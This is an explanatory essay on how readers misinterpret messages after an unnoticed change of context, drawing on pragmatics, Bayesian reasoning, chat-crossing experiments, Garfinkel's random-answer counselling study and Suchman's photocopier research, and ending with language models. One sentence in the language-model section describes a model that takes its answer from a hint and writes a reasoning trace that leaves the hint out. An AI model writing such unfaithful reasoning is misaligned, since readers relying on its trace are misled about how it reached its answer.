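# Misreading messages and machine outputs after an unnoticed change of context

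## How a reader fixes the meaning of a message

Suppose two flatmates, Maya and Tom, share a cat, and whoever gives it breakfast texts the other "Done". One week the vet prescribes a morning tablet. Maya writes to Tom that from now on she will give the tablet and he should feed the cat, but he never gets the message. The next morning she gives the cat its tablet and texts "Done". Tom concludes that the cat has eaten, and it goes hungry. Maya was honest, Tom read her text with ordinary care, and its wording was the same as the day before.

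Linguists and philosophers call the study of how people get from words to what someone means by them pragmatics. Its starting point is that the words alone seldom settle the matter. A reader also brings assumptions about who produced the message, by what process and for what purpose, and about what its words mean. Together these assumptions make up the reader's *interpretive context*. Put as a function,

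M = f(x, c)

where x is the message, c the context and M the meaning. A *silent context change* is a change that makes the reader's interpretive context wrong without an evident mark in the message. In Tom's case x stayed the same while the right c moved from breakfast to tablets, and he went on reading with the old one. The same thing can happen to an officer watching a ship's navigation display, or to someone reading the output of an AI system.

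Many such slips are harmless. If Maya had also fed the cat, Tom's misreading of her text would have had no consequences. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (Abbaschian, 2026) defines a misunderstanding as a distance between the intended and the reconstructed meaning that reaches a threshold, the point at which the reader would act, commit or conclude differently. An error's consequences don't determine how easy it is to find. A large error often produces visible contradictions, while a small one with serious consequences can leave the exchange looking ordinary. Abbaschian doesn't quantify the distance or the threshold, so the definition helps to sort cases but cannot yet measure them.

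### What the parties take for granted

Tom and Maya each relied on something they assumed the other knew. The usual name for what the parties to an exchange take to be known and accepted by all of them is *common ground*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* lists many rival terms, including "mutual knowledge" and "joint belief". *Common Ground* (Stalnaker 2002) defines a proposition as common ground in a group if all the members accept it for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. Accepting is weaker than believing, since people can treat something as true for the sake of argument.

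Speakers have no direct access to the common ground, so each relies on a private belief about what it contains. Stalnaker calls a context defective when these beliefs differ, and notes that everyone involved may fail to notice. Sometimes a remark reveals the defect. In one of his examples, Alice asks Bob, who is holding his baby daughter, "how old is he?", and Bob realizes that she thinks the baby is a boy. If she had asked "how old is the baby?", he would have answered and her mistake would have gone unnoticed.

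Hearers also fill in missing background without being asked. If Alice leaves a meeting saying she has to pick up her sister at the airport, Bob, who didn't know she had a sister, simply assumes that she does. Philosophers call this accommodation. Stalnaker regards it as normal and reasonable, since Alice can be trusted to know whether she has a sister. Accommodation becomes risky when the context has changed, because a hearer who readily assumes whatever makes a remark fit may not question a remark that should have seemed odd.

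Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, describe a two-phase process by which people maintain their common ground. One person presents an utterance, and the other accepts it by giving evidence of having understood. This evidence can be as slight as a nod or a fitting next remark. In a recorded conversation, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she then answers "no". On Clark and Brennan's account, he had not managed to ask his question until she had shown that she understood it.

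The speaker and hearer aim for a modest standard: each must believe that the hearer has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes". The criterion changes with the purpose. In British calls to directory enquiries, customers repeated the telephone number back to the operator more than 70% of the time, but hardly anyone does this with gossip. Repeating the number catches a misheard digit, but not an operator's mistake in looking up the wrong person of the same name. People judge what is sufficient within their interpretive context, so when that context is wrong, they can easily meet the standard and still be talking about different things.

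The medium matters too. Face to face, people share surroundings, see and hear one another, and receive words as they are spoken. Clark and Brennan list only two features that email retains: the reader can reread a message, and the writer can revise it before sending. The reader has to imagine the setting. A text message is little better. Tom could not see the tablet in Maya's hand, and he had no reason to attempt *repair*, the moves such as "who?" or "you mean Tuesday?" that speakers use to signal and fix problems in understanding.

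### Relevance, and revising a reading in mid-exchange

Tom had good reason to read the message as he did. Grice (1975) argued in *Logic and Conversation* that people expect each contribution to a conversation to suit its purpose at that point. One of the maxims he placed under this principle is "Be relevant". Suppose a driver beside an immobile car says, "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers, "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by does not state that the garage is open or has petrol to sell. But he seems to be cooperating, and his reply would be irrelevant unless he thought the garage might be open. He can expect the driver to work this out, so it is part of what he conveys.

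For such an inference, Grice says, a hearer needs the conventional meaning of the words, the maxims, the context, background knowledge, and the fact "(or supposed fact)" that both parties have all this available and assume that they do. After an unnoticed change of context, the parties still assume they share all this, but they no longer do. If the passer-by had missed the word "petrol" and thought the driver wanted somewhere to leave the car, his sentence would have been about parking. The driver would have found it just as relevant and gone to get petrol.

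Looking for relevance therefore helps a reader connect a message with the exchange he believes he is in, which may be the wrong one. Grice listed unsolved problems with the notion, including how relevance shifts during a conversation and how to allow for legitimate changes of subject. His account also assumes a partner with purposes. An instrument has none, so someone reading it has to base the expectation of relevance on what its designers built it to report.

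Readers can change their interpretation as they go. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs*, separates the *prior theory*, which is how a hearer is prepared in advance to interpret a speaker, from the *passing theory*, which is how the hearer does interpret the speaker on the occasion. A theory here is a systematic way of assigning meanings to whatever the speaker might utter. The title comes from Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan comedy, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". The phrase is absurd under the hearer's prior theory, which is a sign that the standard reading is wrong. The similar sound suggests the right reading, and the hearer adopts a passing theory that matches hers. Understanding requires their passing theories to coincide, even if their prior theories differ.

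In Davidson's other main example, the unusual use of a word is deliberate rather than a slip of the tongue. A critic had accused the philosopher Keith Donnellan of sharing the theory of meaning held by Lewis Carroll's Humpty Dumpty, who uses "glory" to mean "a nice knockdown argument". Donnellan answered that he could end his reply with "There's glory for you" and be understood. Readers who knew the background could indeed understand him, but before the dispute the same words from him would have meant something else.

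Davidson concludes that there are no strict rules for arriving at a passing theory, and that people do it by "wit, luck, and wisdom". Philosophers dispute what this implies for the idea of a language as a set of shared conventions, but the distinction between prior and passing theories is useful either way. It shows that to revise a prior theory, a listener needs a clue, in the words or in the background, that the theory does not work. Mrs Malaprop's nonsense supplied such a clue, but "Done" made sense under Tom's prior theory, so he had no reason to look for another. A person who overhears a conversation, or reads a record of it later, is in an even worse position because he cannot ask what the speaker meant.

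### How much an odd message should count

Probability theory gives a way to say how strong a clue is. The figures that follow are invented. Tom thinks there is a 2% chance that the morning arrangement has changed. Then a text arrives reading "Done, second try". The cat rarely needs persuading to eat, so under the old arrangement a text like that has a 5% chance of turning up on a given morning. If Maya is giving tablets, the chance is 50%. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of a change is

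(0.02 × 0.50) / (0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.05) = 0.010 / 0.059

or about 17%. The message is ten times as likely under the new context as under the old, and Tom should still bet on the old one, because changes are rare. A second odd text takes the figure to about 67% and a third to about 95%.

Those last two steps require the messages to be independent given the context. If the cat has lost its appetite, that one cause explains all three texts under the old arrangement, and together they may provide little more evidence than the first alone.

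Suppose instead that Maya always texts a bare "Done", whichever job she has finished. The message is then equally likely in both contexts, so the chance of a change stays at 2%, even after a hundred such texts. Normal messages are evidence against a change only to the extent that a change would have made them less likely. With the earlier figures, half the texts after a change would have been odd, so a plain "Done" lowers the chance from 2% to about 1%.

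Tom needs an *independent check*, a comparison with evidence that does not depend on the source whose output he is reading. He could look at the food bowl. If the bowl is clean and unused on 90% of mornings after a change and on 1% otherwise, finding it that way raises his probability of a change from 2% to about 65%. This assumes that he has thought of the possibility. If he gives it a probability of zero, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero whatever he sees, and that may be a more realistic description of someone who keeps using an old reading.

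Experiments provide evidence that odd remarks make people revise their background assumptions. In *Wonky worlds*, Degen, Tessler and Goodman (2015) told participants that someone had, for example, thrown 15 marbles into a pool, and that a witness had said, "Some of the marbles sank." Marbles nearly always sink, so a standard Bayesian model of a listener predicts that people will be confident that all 15 sank, despite the remark. Participants instead thought it unlikely that all 15 had sunk. For each extra object they would ordinarily have expected to sink, break or the like, their estimate after a "some" remark rose by only about 0.18 of an object. After an uninformative remark such as "Typical", their answers closely followed the ordinary expectation, so they had not forgotten how marbles behave.

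Degen and colleagues then gave the model a second possibility, that the scene is abnormal (a "wonky" world) and ordinary expectations do not apply. The modelled listener works out what happened and which kind of world it happened in at the same time. The mean squared error for the estimated number of objects fell from 14.53 to 2.15, though some improvement was to be expected because the researchers had tuned the new model to those answers. Better support comes from a further experiment, in which 60 participants judged whether the objects in the story were normal and gave ratings that closely matched the tuned model's predictions. However, the model fit best when its starting probability of an abnormal world was 50%. People told a strange story by an experimenter may well be that suspicious, but Tom probably is not when he reads his flatmate's texts over coffee.

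A message may also seem odd because its source was careless. *Irrational Speaker or Wonky World*, by He and Kaiser, compares models in which the listener revises the common ground, lowers her opinion of the speaker's rationality, or does both. A reader who blames every odd message on a careless source will be slow to notice that the context has changed.

### Text from a language model

Some messages come from a language model, which is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train the model to predict the next fragment of text in an enormous collection of writing, adjusting the weights to reduce its errors. To produce a reply, the model calculates how likely each possible next fragment is, given the text in its *context window*, the limited amount it can take into account at one time. The software selects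 one fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation, so a reply of a few hundred words takes hundreds of rounds.

Besides what the user has typed, the context window usually holds other text, which may include the operating company's instructions, retrieved documents, web search results and the model's own earlier output. The user often sees only part of this. Two people can ask the same model the same question and get different answers because the hidden instructions differ. A long task can also outgrow the window. The software may then replace older text with a summary, which engineers call compaction, and a detail missing from the summary no longer affects what the model writes unless something restores it. Worden (2026) asserts in *AI and World Models* that language models have no stable representation of a common ground with their users. Even if that claim is too strong, misreadings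 can arise because information that user and model could both rely on in the morning may have left the window by the afternoon, with no sign of the loss in the model's fluent prose.

After the first stage of training, developers commonly use *reinforcement learning*. The model attempts a task, a person or an automatic test scores the attempt, and the training procedure changes the model's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. In mathematics and programming, the score can depend entirely on whether the final result is correct, in which case training does not directly reward or penalise how the model words the steps in between.

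Those steps form the *reasoning trace*, or chain of thought, which is the text a model writes before its answer. People read it to see how the model reached the answer, but how well this works depends on the trace's legibility and faithfulness. *Legibility* is how well a reader can follow the trace. *Faithfulness* is how far the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer. A model may take the answer from a hint in the question and then write a clear derivation that leaves out the hint, which makes the trace legible but unfaithful. A trace can also be faithful but illegible, when the answer closely depends on clipped phrases and strange word choices that no outsider can follow. Researchers can also examine the model's internal activity with a *probe*, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as whether a statement is true, though someone still has to know what the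 probe's output means.

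## Conversations crossed without the speakers' knowledge

Two people talking don't have to understand each other perfectly the first time, because either can stop to sort out a problem. In *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), Schegloff, Jefferson and Sacks used a large collection of taped conversations to work out who does this and when. Usually the speaker breaks off and rephrases before finishing the sentence. A listener can also signal the problem, with a general "Huh?", a more specific question such as "Who?" or "All the what?", or a guess for the speaker to confirm. For example, when Lori calls single beds "awfully thin", Ellen asks whether she means narrow.

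Listeners who are puzzled by a turn nearly always query it in the next one, often after a short pause that gives the speaker a last chance to fix the problem unprompted. If the listener replies without noticing the problem, the speaker can still correct the misunderstanding. In one recording, Annie asks Zebrach which ones are closed and which are open. He answers "Most of 'em" and starts pointing, and she tells him she meant the roads, not the shelters. His pointing revealed the mistake. If he had only said "Most of 'em", Annie could have taken an answer about shelters for an answer about roads.

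Acknowledgements such as "mm hm" reveal much less about what the listener has understood. For example, Hannah says that a man is going to make his own paintings, and Bea says "Mm hm". Hannah then changes "paintings" to "frames", and Bea says "Yeah". Bea acknowledged both versions, so Hannah could learn little from the first "Mm hm".

Schegloff and colleagues also explain why listeners rarely correct a speaker outright. A listener who understands a remark well enough to correct it usually understands it well enough to reply, and does that instead. Listeners ask for repair when something keeps them from replying. Tom had no such difficulty when he read "Done" over breakfast, so he had no reason to ask.

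In *Universal Principles in the Repair of Communication Problems*, Dingemanse, Roberts and colleagues (2015) filmed families and friends chatting in twelve languages from eight language families, including Mandarin, Argentine Sign Language and Siwu, a language of Ghana. In 48.5 hours of talk, they counted 2,053 occasions on which a listener signalled trouble with what someone had just said, or one every 1.4 minutes. Speakers of all twelve languages relied on the same three kinds of signal: an open "Huh?", a request for one missing piece, or a guess to confirm. These made up 92% of cases on average. People tended to choose the most specific signal they could, and used "Huh?" more when there was noise or they were busy with something else. The signal and the fix together took about as long as the remark that had caused the trouble.

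These figures cover only the trouble that a listener noticed and mentioned, so they may overstate how closely people monitor their understanding. In a recording, a misunderstanding that neither speaker discovers looks the same as understanding. The setting was also favourable, since the speakers knew one another and were together. *Conversational repairs on Reddit* reports that people in written exchanges online often begin a repair that nobody completes. To measure what share of misreadings people catch, an experimenter has to cause misreadings deliberately.

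### Two chats and four crossings

In *Do We Notice when Communication Goes Awry*, Galantucci and Roberts (2014) began by describing to 20 students and professors a scene in which someone chatting with one partner suddenly starts writing as if to another. All 20 expected the first partner to notice.

The researchers then created that situation in two studies. In the first, 20 students worked in pairs. The members of a pair met briefly, went to separate rooms and chatted by instant messaging for 15 minutes to find the differences in colouring between their copies of a cartoon of five famous people. At the same time, a second pair they didn't know about was doing the same task with five other famous people against another background. Four times during the chat, for 30 seconds each time, the software connected every participant to a random member of the other pair. Nothing on the screen marked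 the switch, and all incoming messages still appeared in red after the word "Partner:". The second study repeated this with 20 new students and a looser task, discussing which of the five people they would most and least like to spend a day with.

*Surprising blindness to conversational incoherence in both instant messaging and face-to-face speech* (Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci, 2016) reproduces part of one session from its first study. One pair, here called Ann and Alex, has a cartoon with a man in a toga. The other pair, Beth and Ben, has a cartoon with Mother Teresa and Cleopatra. Ann asks Alex about the blonde woman behind the man in the toga. Alex replies "she looks like a singer", but the software delivers this to Beth. Ann instead receives "i also have a butterfly next to it", which Ben meant for Beth and which was apparently about a flower. Ann doesn't query it. Ben then remarks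 that it feels as if they had only just arrived, and Ann answers "i know", which makes sense to Ben as a reply. Moments later, Ann tells Alex that there is something next to the man in the toga, and that she can't tell whether it is a butterfly or a kite.

Beth, meanwhile, did notice something and asked, "who looks like a singer?" By then the crossing was over, so her question went to Ben, who had never written the line. He answered that it was Cleopatra, who seemed to have a makeshift microphone in her hand. Beth had asked for repair in the normal way and got a sensible answer, which hid the problem. Asking for repair works only if the question reaches the person who wrote the puzzling message, and the crossing had made that assumption false.

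After the chat, participants answered general questions, such as whether the conversation had gone smoothly and whether they had noticed anything unusual. Then they read that half the people in the study had received some messages that a stranger meant for someone else. They had to say whether they thought they were in this crossed group or the other one, and they earned $3 for a correct answer. Galantucci and Roberts left out people whose choice contradicted all their earlier answers, such as those who chose the crossed group after reporting a smooth chat with nothing odd in it. The remaining participants had all been in the crossed group, and 11 of 19 in the first study and 10 of 15 in the second said so.

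The messages contained clues that the conversations had been crossed. In each study, all but three participants received at least one reference to a person or object that was not in their cartoon and had not come up before. Four outside judges read transcripts, half from crossed chats and half from ordinary ones. They misclassified only 1 of the 20 crossed transcripts from the first study and 4 of the 20 from the second.

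But the judges knew that crossings existed, had unlimited time, and had no conversation of their own to keep going. People are much more likely to notice a change if they know it might happen. *Change deafness* (Jarrett, 2011) describes telephone experiments by Kimberly Fenn and colleagues in which one female interviewer replaced another partway through a call. In the first two experiments, 1 person of 16 and 1 of 24 noticed. When the researchers warned people that the voice might change, 9 of 12 did. The judges in the chat study had the equivalent of that warning. Their success shows that the text contained enough evidence, but it isn't a fair standard for someone who has never considered that their chat partner might be swapped.

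### Allowing for guesses

Galantucci and Roberts also ran each study with ten new students and no crossings. Four of the ten in the first study and two of the ten in the second still said they had been in the crossed group. People in psychology experiments tend to suspect that something is being hidden from them, so some participants in the crossed chats presumably gave the right answer out of suspicion, without having noticed anything.

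A simple calculation gives an idea of how many. Suppose that a share *d* of participants really notice the crossing, and that the others choose the crossed group as often as the controls did, a share *g*. The total share choosing it, *h*, is then

h = d + (1 − d)g, so d = (h − g) / (1 − g)

The control figures include everyone, so a fair comparison must also include the participants whom Galantucci and Roberts excluded. The counts are then 12 of 20 in the first study and 14 of 20 in the second. With these counts, the formula gives real detection rates of 33% in the first study, 63% in the second and 50% in the two combined. The published combined figure, without this correction, was 21 of 34, or 62%.

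These estimates are fragile. The first study's 33% would fall to 20% if one more control had given a false report, and rise to 43% if one fewer had. In the combined data, the crossed group chose "crossed" 35 percentage points more often than the controls (rough 95% interval: 10 to 60 points). The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because two people in the same chat are not independent observations. Participants did detect something, but perhaps half missed the change, and the data are also consistent with a considerably higher or lower share.

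Galantucci and Roberts emphasise that detection was never significantly better than chance, which they define as 50%. This is an odd baseline, because people who noticed nothing and answered honestly would all choose the ordinary group rather than split evenly. The controls' 30% is a better baseline, and compared with it the participants look less oblivious than "no better than chance" suggests.

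Because of how and when the question was asked, the answers also don't distinguish people who noticed nothing from people who noticed a strange message, put it down to a careless partner and forgot about it. That difference would matter to a psychologist studying attention, but it matters little here, because both groups went on believing that all the messages came from one partner.

The participants also had little reason to be careful. The $3 question came as a surprise at the end, and misunderstanding the colour of a shawl had no consequences. The detection rates can't be applied to people with something to lose, who could well do better.

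Comparing the two partners' screens would have exposed every crossing that carried a message. Partners' transcripts are identical in an ordinary chat, but in a crossed session all four transcripts differ, and the partners would have found lines that neither had written to the other. While the chat was still running, the closest substitute was to quote the odd message and ask, "Did you write this?" Beth's question was similar, but it assumed that Ben had written the message.

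### Planted messages

When real chats are crossed, the amount of incoherence depends on chance, because a stray message can happen to fit. Roberts, Langstein and Galantucci (2016), in *(In)sensitivity to incoherence in human communication*, planted fake messages instead. Forty students chatted in pairs about photographs of six famous people, and the software replaced one message from each student with a fake about a celebrity who was not in the photographs, such as "of these six Oprahs kind of an icon for women like me". In a second study with 40 students, the celebrity was in the photographs but the message implied the wrong gender for its supposed sender, so that a man the recipient had just met seemed to be writing about "women like me".

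After setting aside unreliable guessers, Roberts and colleagues found that 20 of 35 students detected the absent celebrity and 22 of 33 the wrong gender. As a better test for guessing than before, they told all the students that one message had been a fake and asked them to find it in the transcript, accepting any choice within three lines. All 42 students counted as detectors passed. That is 42 of the original 80, close to the half that the corrected figures from the crossed chats suggest. One student who failed had guessed correctly that his chat contained a fake, but only because his partner's mention of watching *Inglourious Basterds* had struck him as suspicious.

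Passing the test doesn't prove that a student had noticed the fake message during the chat. Of 26 students who had said that every message came from their partner and who then did the search, 12 found the fake. This is also the most useful result for anyone designing a safeguard, because nearly half of those who had missed the evidence on their screens found it when told to look.

The same researchers then tested live conversation, where a face and a voice provide clues that typed chat lacks. Each of 30 participants was paired with a stranger who was working for the experimenters. The pair spent about 15 minutes ranking odd questions, such as whether a tree or a cave would make the better permanent home. At least eight minutes in, while the participant was silent, the stranger said clearly, "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", a well-known example of a grammatical sentence with no meaning.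 A minute later an experimenter stopped the conversation. Ten of the 30 participants said that they had been in a group that heard a nonsensical sentence. Those who thought they hadn't rated their confidence at 8.8 out of 10 on average.

Only one of the ten could then pick the sentence out of a list with 20 other nonsensical ones. Roberts and colleagues attribute this to forgetting, because people remember meaningless material poorly. Guessing would produce the same result, and they report no comparison group that heard only ordinary talk. If people guessed at the 30% rate of the chat controls, nine of the 30 would have reported a nonsensical sentence without hearing one. That rate comes from a different setting and may not apply, but it means the number who truly noticed could be anywhere from one to ten.

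Roberts, Galantucci and Langstein later published this experiment in *Content deafness* (2018), titled after their name for the effect. The experiment bears less directly on changes of context than the crossed chats do, because the nonsensical sentence did not come from another conversation. Ben's message about the butterfly made sense in its original conversation, so a reader could in principle have worked out that there was another conversation. Missing the nonsensical sentence suggests that people can read a remark without taking in much of its meaning, which is one way to miss a change of context but not the only one.

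### Advice from a list of random answers

People can also attend closely to every word and still not notice that their basic assumption is wrong. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel demonstrated this in the 1950s with an experiment described in *Common Sense Knowledge of Social Structures (1959)* (Garfinkel, 2019). Ten undergraduates came to try out what they believed was a new way of giving people advice. Each explained a serious personal problem over an intercom to a supposed student counsellor in the next room, then asked at least ten yes-or-no questions. After each answer, the student unplugged the line and recorded his thoughts. The counsellor was actually an experimenter reading from a fixed list of answers, half yes and half no, whose order came from a table of random numbers.

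Garfinkel prints two of the sessions in full. One student, who was Jewish, asked whether to keep dating a gentile girl despite his father's unease. The other was struggling in physics and thinking of switching to mathematics. Both received the same first nine answers: no, yes, yes, yes, no, no, yes, no, no. Each student read the sequence as a course of advice about his own life. In the notation used earlier, *x* was identical for both, and each student supplied all of *c*.

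The students also found explanations when the answers contradicted each other. The first student heard that he should stop seeing the girl. Two questions later, he heard that he should keep seeing her even if his father's approval turned out to be insincere. He was surprised, and supposed that the counsellor didn't know what his father was like. Later he asked whether he should tell his future children about their parents' religious difference or let them believe there had never been one. The reply was "no", which didn't choose between the two options. He took it as advice to tell them, and said he more or less agreed.

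The physics student asked early on whether he could get his degree, and the answer was yes. Later he heard that he would not be able to develop good study habits. When he asked whether he could still get the degree given this, the answer was no. Because his question took the bad news into account, the reversal looked like a reasonable change of opinion. By the end he had concluded that it was "rather foolish" to go on working towards a degree.

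Garfinkel found that students across the group made sense of the answers in the same ways. They waited for later answers to clear up earlier ones, decided that the counsellor had learned more in the meantime, or blamed their own phrasing. They also attributed to him ideas that came from their own questions. The physics student asked whether he should go to school every night after supper to study, heard "no", and reported that the counsellor had told him not to. Some students suspected a trick, but their suspicion faded when an answer made sense, particularly if it agreed with what they already wanted to do. Even the suspicious students tended to read the answers as deliberate deception, and found it very hard to grasp that the answers had nothing to do with them.

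Garfinkel called this way of reading the documentary method of interpretation, a term he took from the sociologist Karl Mannheim. The reader treats each remark as evidence of an underlying pattern and uses the pattern to decide what the next remark means. The remarks can then no longer count as evidence against the pattern. If a student could have made sense of a yes and a no equally well, an answer that made sense was no evidence that anyone had listened to the question.

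The students needed to ask a question whose answer they already knew and an attentive counsellor would also know. The physics student, for example, could have asked, "Did I say I was studying physics?" A random answer is wrong half the time, so five such questions would have produced at least one wrong answer about 97% of the time. Neither of the two printed sessions includes such a question, and asking one would have meant doubting a person who was apparently trying to help.

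The demonstration is good evidence of how much incoherence people can absorb, but weak evidence of how often they do so in ordinary talk. Garfinkel doesn't report how many participants reacted in each way, the answers came with a counsellor's authority, and a bare yes or no leaves more room for interpretation than almost any other message.

### Why people miss it

In Penn Today's *What we have here is a failure to communicate*, Gareth Roberts offers several explanations for his results without choosing between them. People may force what they heard to fit the conversation. They may not want to interrupt, they may not be paying attention, or they may care less about the information than about the pleasure of talking.

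Grice argued that hearers assume remarks are relevant, so one would expect them to force a remark to fit. Garfinkel's recordings show people doing this, and Ann's search for a butterfly looks like another instance. The explanation is less convincing for "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously", because it is hard to imagine how anyone could have found that relevant to a discussion about living in a cave. Inattention is more plausible there. Roberts and colleagues cite earlier research in which people settled for an understanding just good enough for their task.

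Politeness explains some of the silence. Asking "what?" holds up the conversation and can suggest that the other person has said something stupid. But the final question came afterwards, in private, with money for a correct answer, so a student who had kept quiet out of courtesy could have spoken up then. Politeness can explain the answers as well only if people let an oddity pass and then forgot it, which Roberts and colleagues think likely. They also point out that detection was lowest face to face, where the pressure to be pleasant is strongest. That comparison is shaky because the live experiment also replaced text that stayed on the screen with a single spoken sentence.

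The idea that conversation is often more about company than information goes back to the anthropologist Bronisław Malinowski, who wrote of "phatic" talk that creates and maintains social ties. It predicts that people will notice a remark that clashes with who their partner is more readily than one that clashes with the facts. Students detected the wrong gender more often than the absent celebrity, by 67% to 57%, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. The idea also implies that people should do better when accuracy matters. Galantucci and Roberts take the strict protocols of pilots and control towers as a sign that exact communication requires effort and doesn't come naturally, but none of their experiments varied the stakes. Garfinkel's students were asking about their families and careers and had every reason to care about the content of the answers, so indifference to information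 can't be the whole explanation.

Several of these causes could affect the same person within a minute. An experimenter could begin to separate them by stopping the chat just after a crossing and asking the person what the last message meant. Someone who had forced it to fit would offer an interpretation, someone who had been polite would admit that it was strange, and someone who had not been paying attention would have trouble recalling it.

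## A photocopier's instructions, and clarification by chatbots

Beth's question, "who looks like a singer?", reached a person, though the wrong one. For *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) filmed people asking each other similar questions in front of a photocopier that had no way to receive them. The copier was a large machine with an attached computer that ran an "expert help system", which showed instructions on a video display and replaced them as the user carried them out.

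Users of the same copier without the help system had complained that it was "too complicated", which puzzled its designers. Suchman, an anthropologist working at Xerox, spent about 20 hours watching new users in offices but was as confused as they were, so she began recording video. She filmed first-time users of the version with the help system, often in pairs, because people working together tell each other what they think is going on. In her transcripts, she put everything the users said and did next to the few actions the machine could register.

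### What the copier registered

At the start of a job, the user answered questions about the original and the copies, such as whether the original was bound. The program matched the answers to a plan, a fixed series of steps, and then treated the user's actions as steps in that plan.

The photocopier could detect very little of what its users did. Sensors registered when someone put paper in a tray or opened or closed a cover, and the computer registered choices on the display. Neither registered the users' conversation, their search for the right latch or the marks on the page. A display often listed several actions, but only the last had to be one that the sensors could detect. If a user got an earlier one wrong, the next display appeared anyway, and she naturally took it as confirmation of everything she had done so far.

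To choose an instruction, the program started at the last step of the plan and checked whether the copier was ready for it. If a condition was not met, it went back to the step that would meet it. This worked well for two users who found that their page was larger than standard paper and went back to the opening questions to select a reduction. The original was already on the glass with the cover closed, so the program skipped the instructions for placing it and went directly to the one for the Start button.

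Later the same method failed the same two users. They wanted two-sided copies of a bound document, but the two-sided feeder took only loose sheets, so they had first made a loose master copy. When the two-sided copies came out with the pages in the wrong order, they decided to run the master through again. But the instructions on the display were to open the copier and place the bound original on the glass. They waited, then lifted the feeder and lowered it again, hoping the machine would register the step as done. Finally one of them suggested returning to the question about whether the original was bound and answering no, and the other agreed that it was "not anymore."

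The users' first answer was true when they gave it, but became false once they made the master copy. The sensors registered nothing that contradicted the answer, so the program kept using it. In this case the machine had the outdated context, and the users could fix the problem only after working out which of their answers was causing it.

### A false alarm and a garden path

The two stages of this job also confused a pair here called Nina and Paula, who wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. The plan was to copy each page once to make a loose master, then copy the master five times. An overview at the beginning explained this, but they evidently hadn't taken it in.

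They copied the first page. The display moved on to the next instruction, to slide the cover aside and remove the original, which suggested that nothing was wrong. Then Nina saw a single sheet in the output tray and pointed out that they were supposed to have five. Paula asked, "What do we do then?" Both studied the display, which still showed the next step in making the master.

The machine had registered one page copied, as planned. Suchman calls this a false alarm, because the users found evidence of a mistake where there was none. They noticed the apparent trouble at once, but the system had detected no fault, so it offered no remedy. When the master was complete, they assumed the copier would make the other four copies by itself, and waited. After 11 seconds they guessed that they had to go through the whole procedure five times. The display showed an instruction to lower the feeder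 the whole time. Following it would have led to the second stage, but it looked like tidying up to people who thought the copying was finished.

In a garden path, the user makes a real mistake and the machine's response seems to confirm that she was right. Another pair, here called Carol and Dawn, wanted four copies of a loose three-page document. They apparently didn't read the displayed instruction to put all the pages in the feeder, perhaps because they were used to older copiers that took one page at a time.

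| What Carol did | What she took it to mean | What the machine registered | What the display showed next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put page 1 in the feeder | The first page is ready | A document is in the feeder | Press Start |
| Pressed Start, and four copies came out | Page 1 is finished | The job is finished | The copies are made; remove the original |
| Took out page 1 | There is room for page 2 | The feeder is empty | Remove the copies |
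| Put in page 2 | The second page is ready | A document is in the feeder | Remove the original |

After the four copies came out, Carol asked, "So it made four of the first?" Anyone who knew the copier would have realized from this that she had more pages and had loaded them wrongly. She looked at the display for an answer, and its statement that the copies had been made was consistent with her view. The problem became apparent only at the last instruction in the table, which Carol read aloud. She replied that she had moved the original and put in the second page. She then waited for the machine to copy it, but the program would not proceed until she removed that page.

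The mistake had happened several steps earlier, and nothing on the display indicated it. A message such as "4 copies of a 1-page document" might have exposed it after the first run. Suchman accepts that a programmer could have added a test for a single sheet. She regards such tests as a substitute for what an observer learns from listening to the users, and each one catches only a mistake that a designer has foreseen.

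### An instruction that comes back

Users interpreted the copier's behavior as they would a person's in conversation. They took a new instruction to mean that their last action had been right, and a long silence to mean that it was incomplete. A repeated instruction was harder to interpret. Someone copying a book expects to see "place the next page on the glass" repeatedly, as a prompt to copy another page. But when a person repeats a request after you have tried to carry it out, they usually mean that the attempt failed.

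The copier also repeated an instruction when a user had undone the step it described, a reason for repetition that has no counterpart in conversation. To copy a page from a book, the user had to lift the large hinged feeder, lay the book on the glass underneath and slide a small cover over it. Several users mistook the whole feeder for the "document cover" and closed it instead. The program then detected that the feeder was down and again displayed the instruction to lift it.

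One pair took this old instruction for a new one. "You must have done that," one of them said, referring to sliding the cover firmly to the left. Her partner replied that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down". Another pair recognized the repetition and tried several explanations. They had done everything on the list, so they first concluded that the machine would do the rest by itself. When nothing happened, one of them noticed that the instruction gave placing the document as the reason for lifting the feeder. She inferred that the document was lying wrongly on the glass, which the copier could not detect. Eventually they noticed the word "slide", looked for something that slid, and found the small cover.

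In the notation used earlier, *x* was the same each time, and the users had to guess *c*. The program had gone back because the feeder was down, so it had the information needed to identify *c*. The message "The feeder is closed and needs to be open" would have ruled out both of the pair's wrong explanations.

Suchman doesn't report how often these misreadings happened, and she chose tasks that she knew gave new users trouble. Her transcripts are good evidence of how the misreadings arise, but not of how common they were.

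### Chatbots that seldom ask

Unlike the copier, a chatbot can read what the user types. If Carol had typed "So it made four of the first?" to a current language model, the model could probably have worked out that she had more pages, but she would have had to think of typing it. A human helper who is unsure what someone wants can also ask, and researchers have measured how often language models ask in such cases.

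Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, took 100 conversations from each of three collections: emotional support, English lessons, and attempts to persuade people to donate to charity. For each message by the supporter, teacher or persuader, they had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 write its own version from the conversation up to that point. They then used GPT-4 to label requests for clarification, follow-up questions and plain acknowledgements in both versions. On average, GPT-3.5's messages were 77.5% less likely than the originals to contain one of these.

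Human supporters asked for clarification in 3.1% of their messages and teachers in 3.8%. GPT-3.5 never asked for it as a supporter and did so in only 0.6% of its messages as a teacher. But in the English lessons, the model asked follow-up questions almost as often as the teachers (11.6% of messages against 12.0%), though often at different points.

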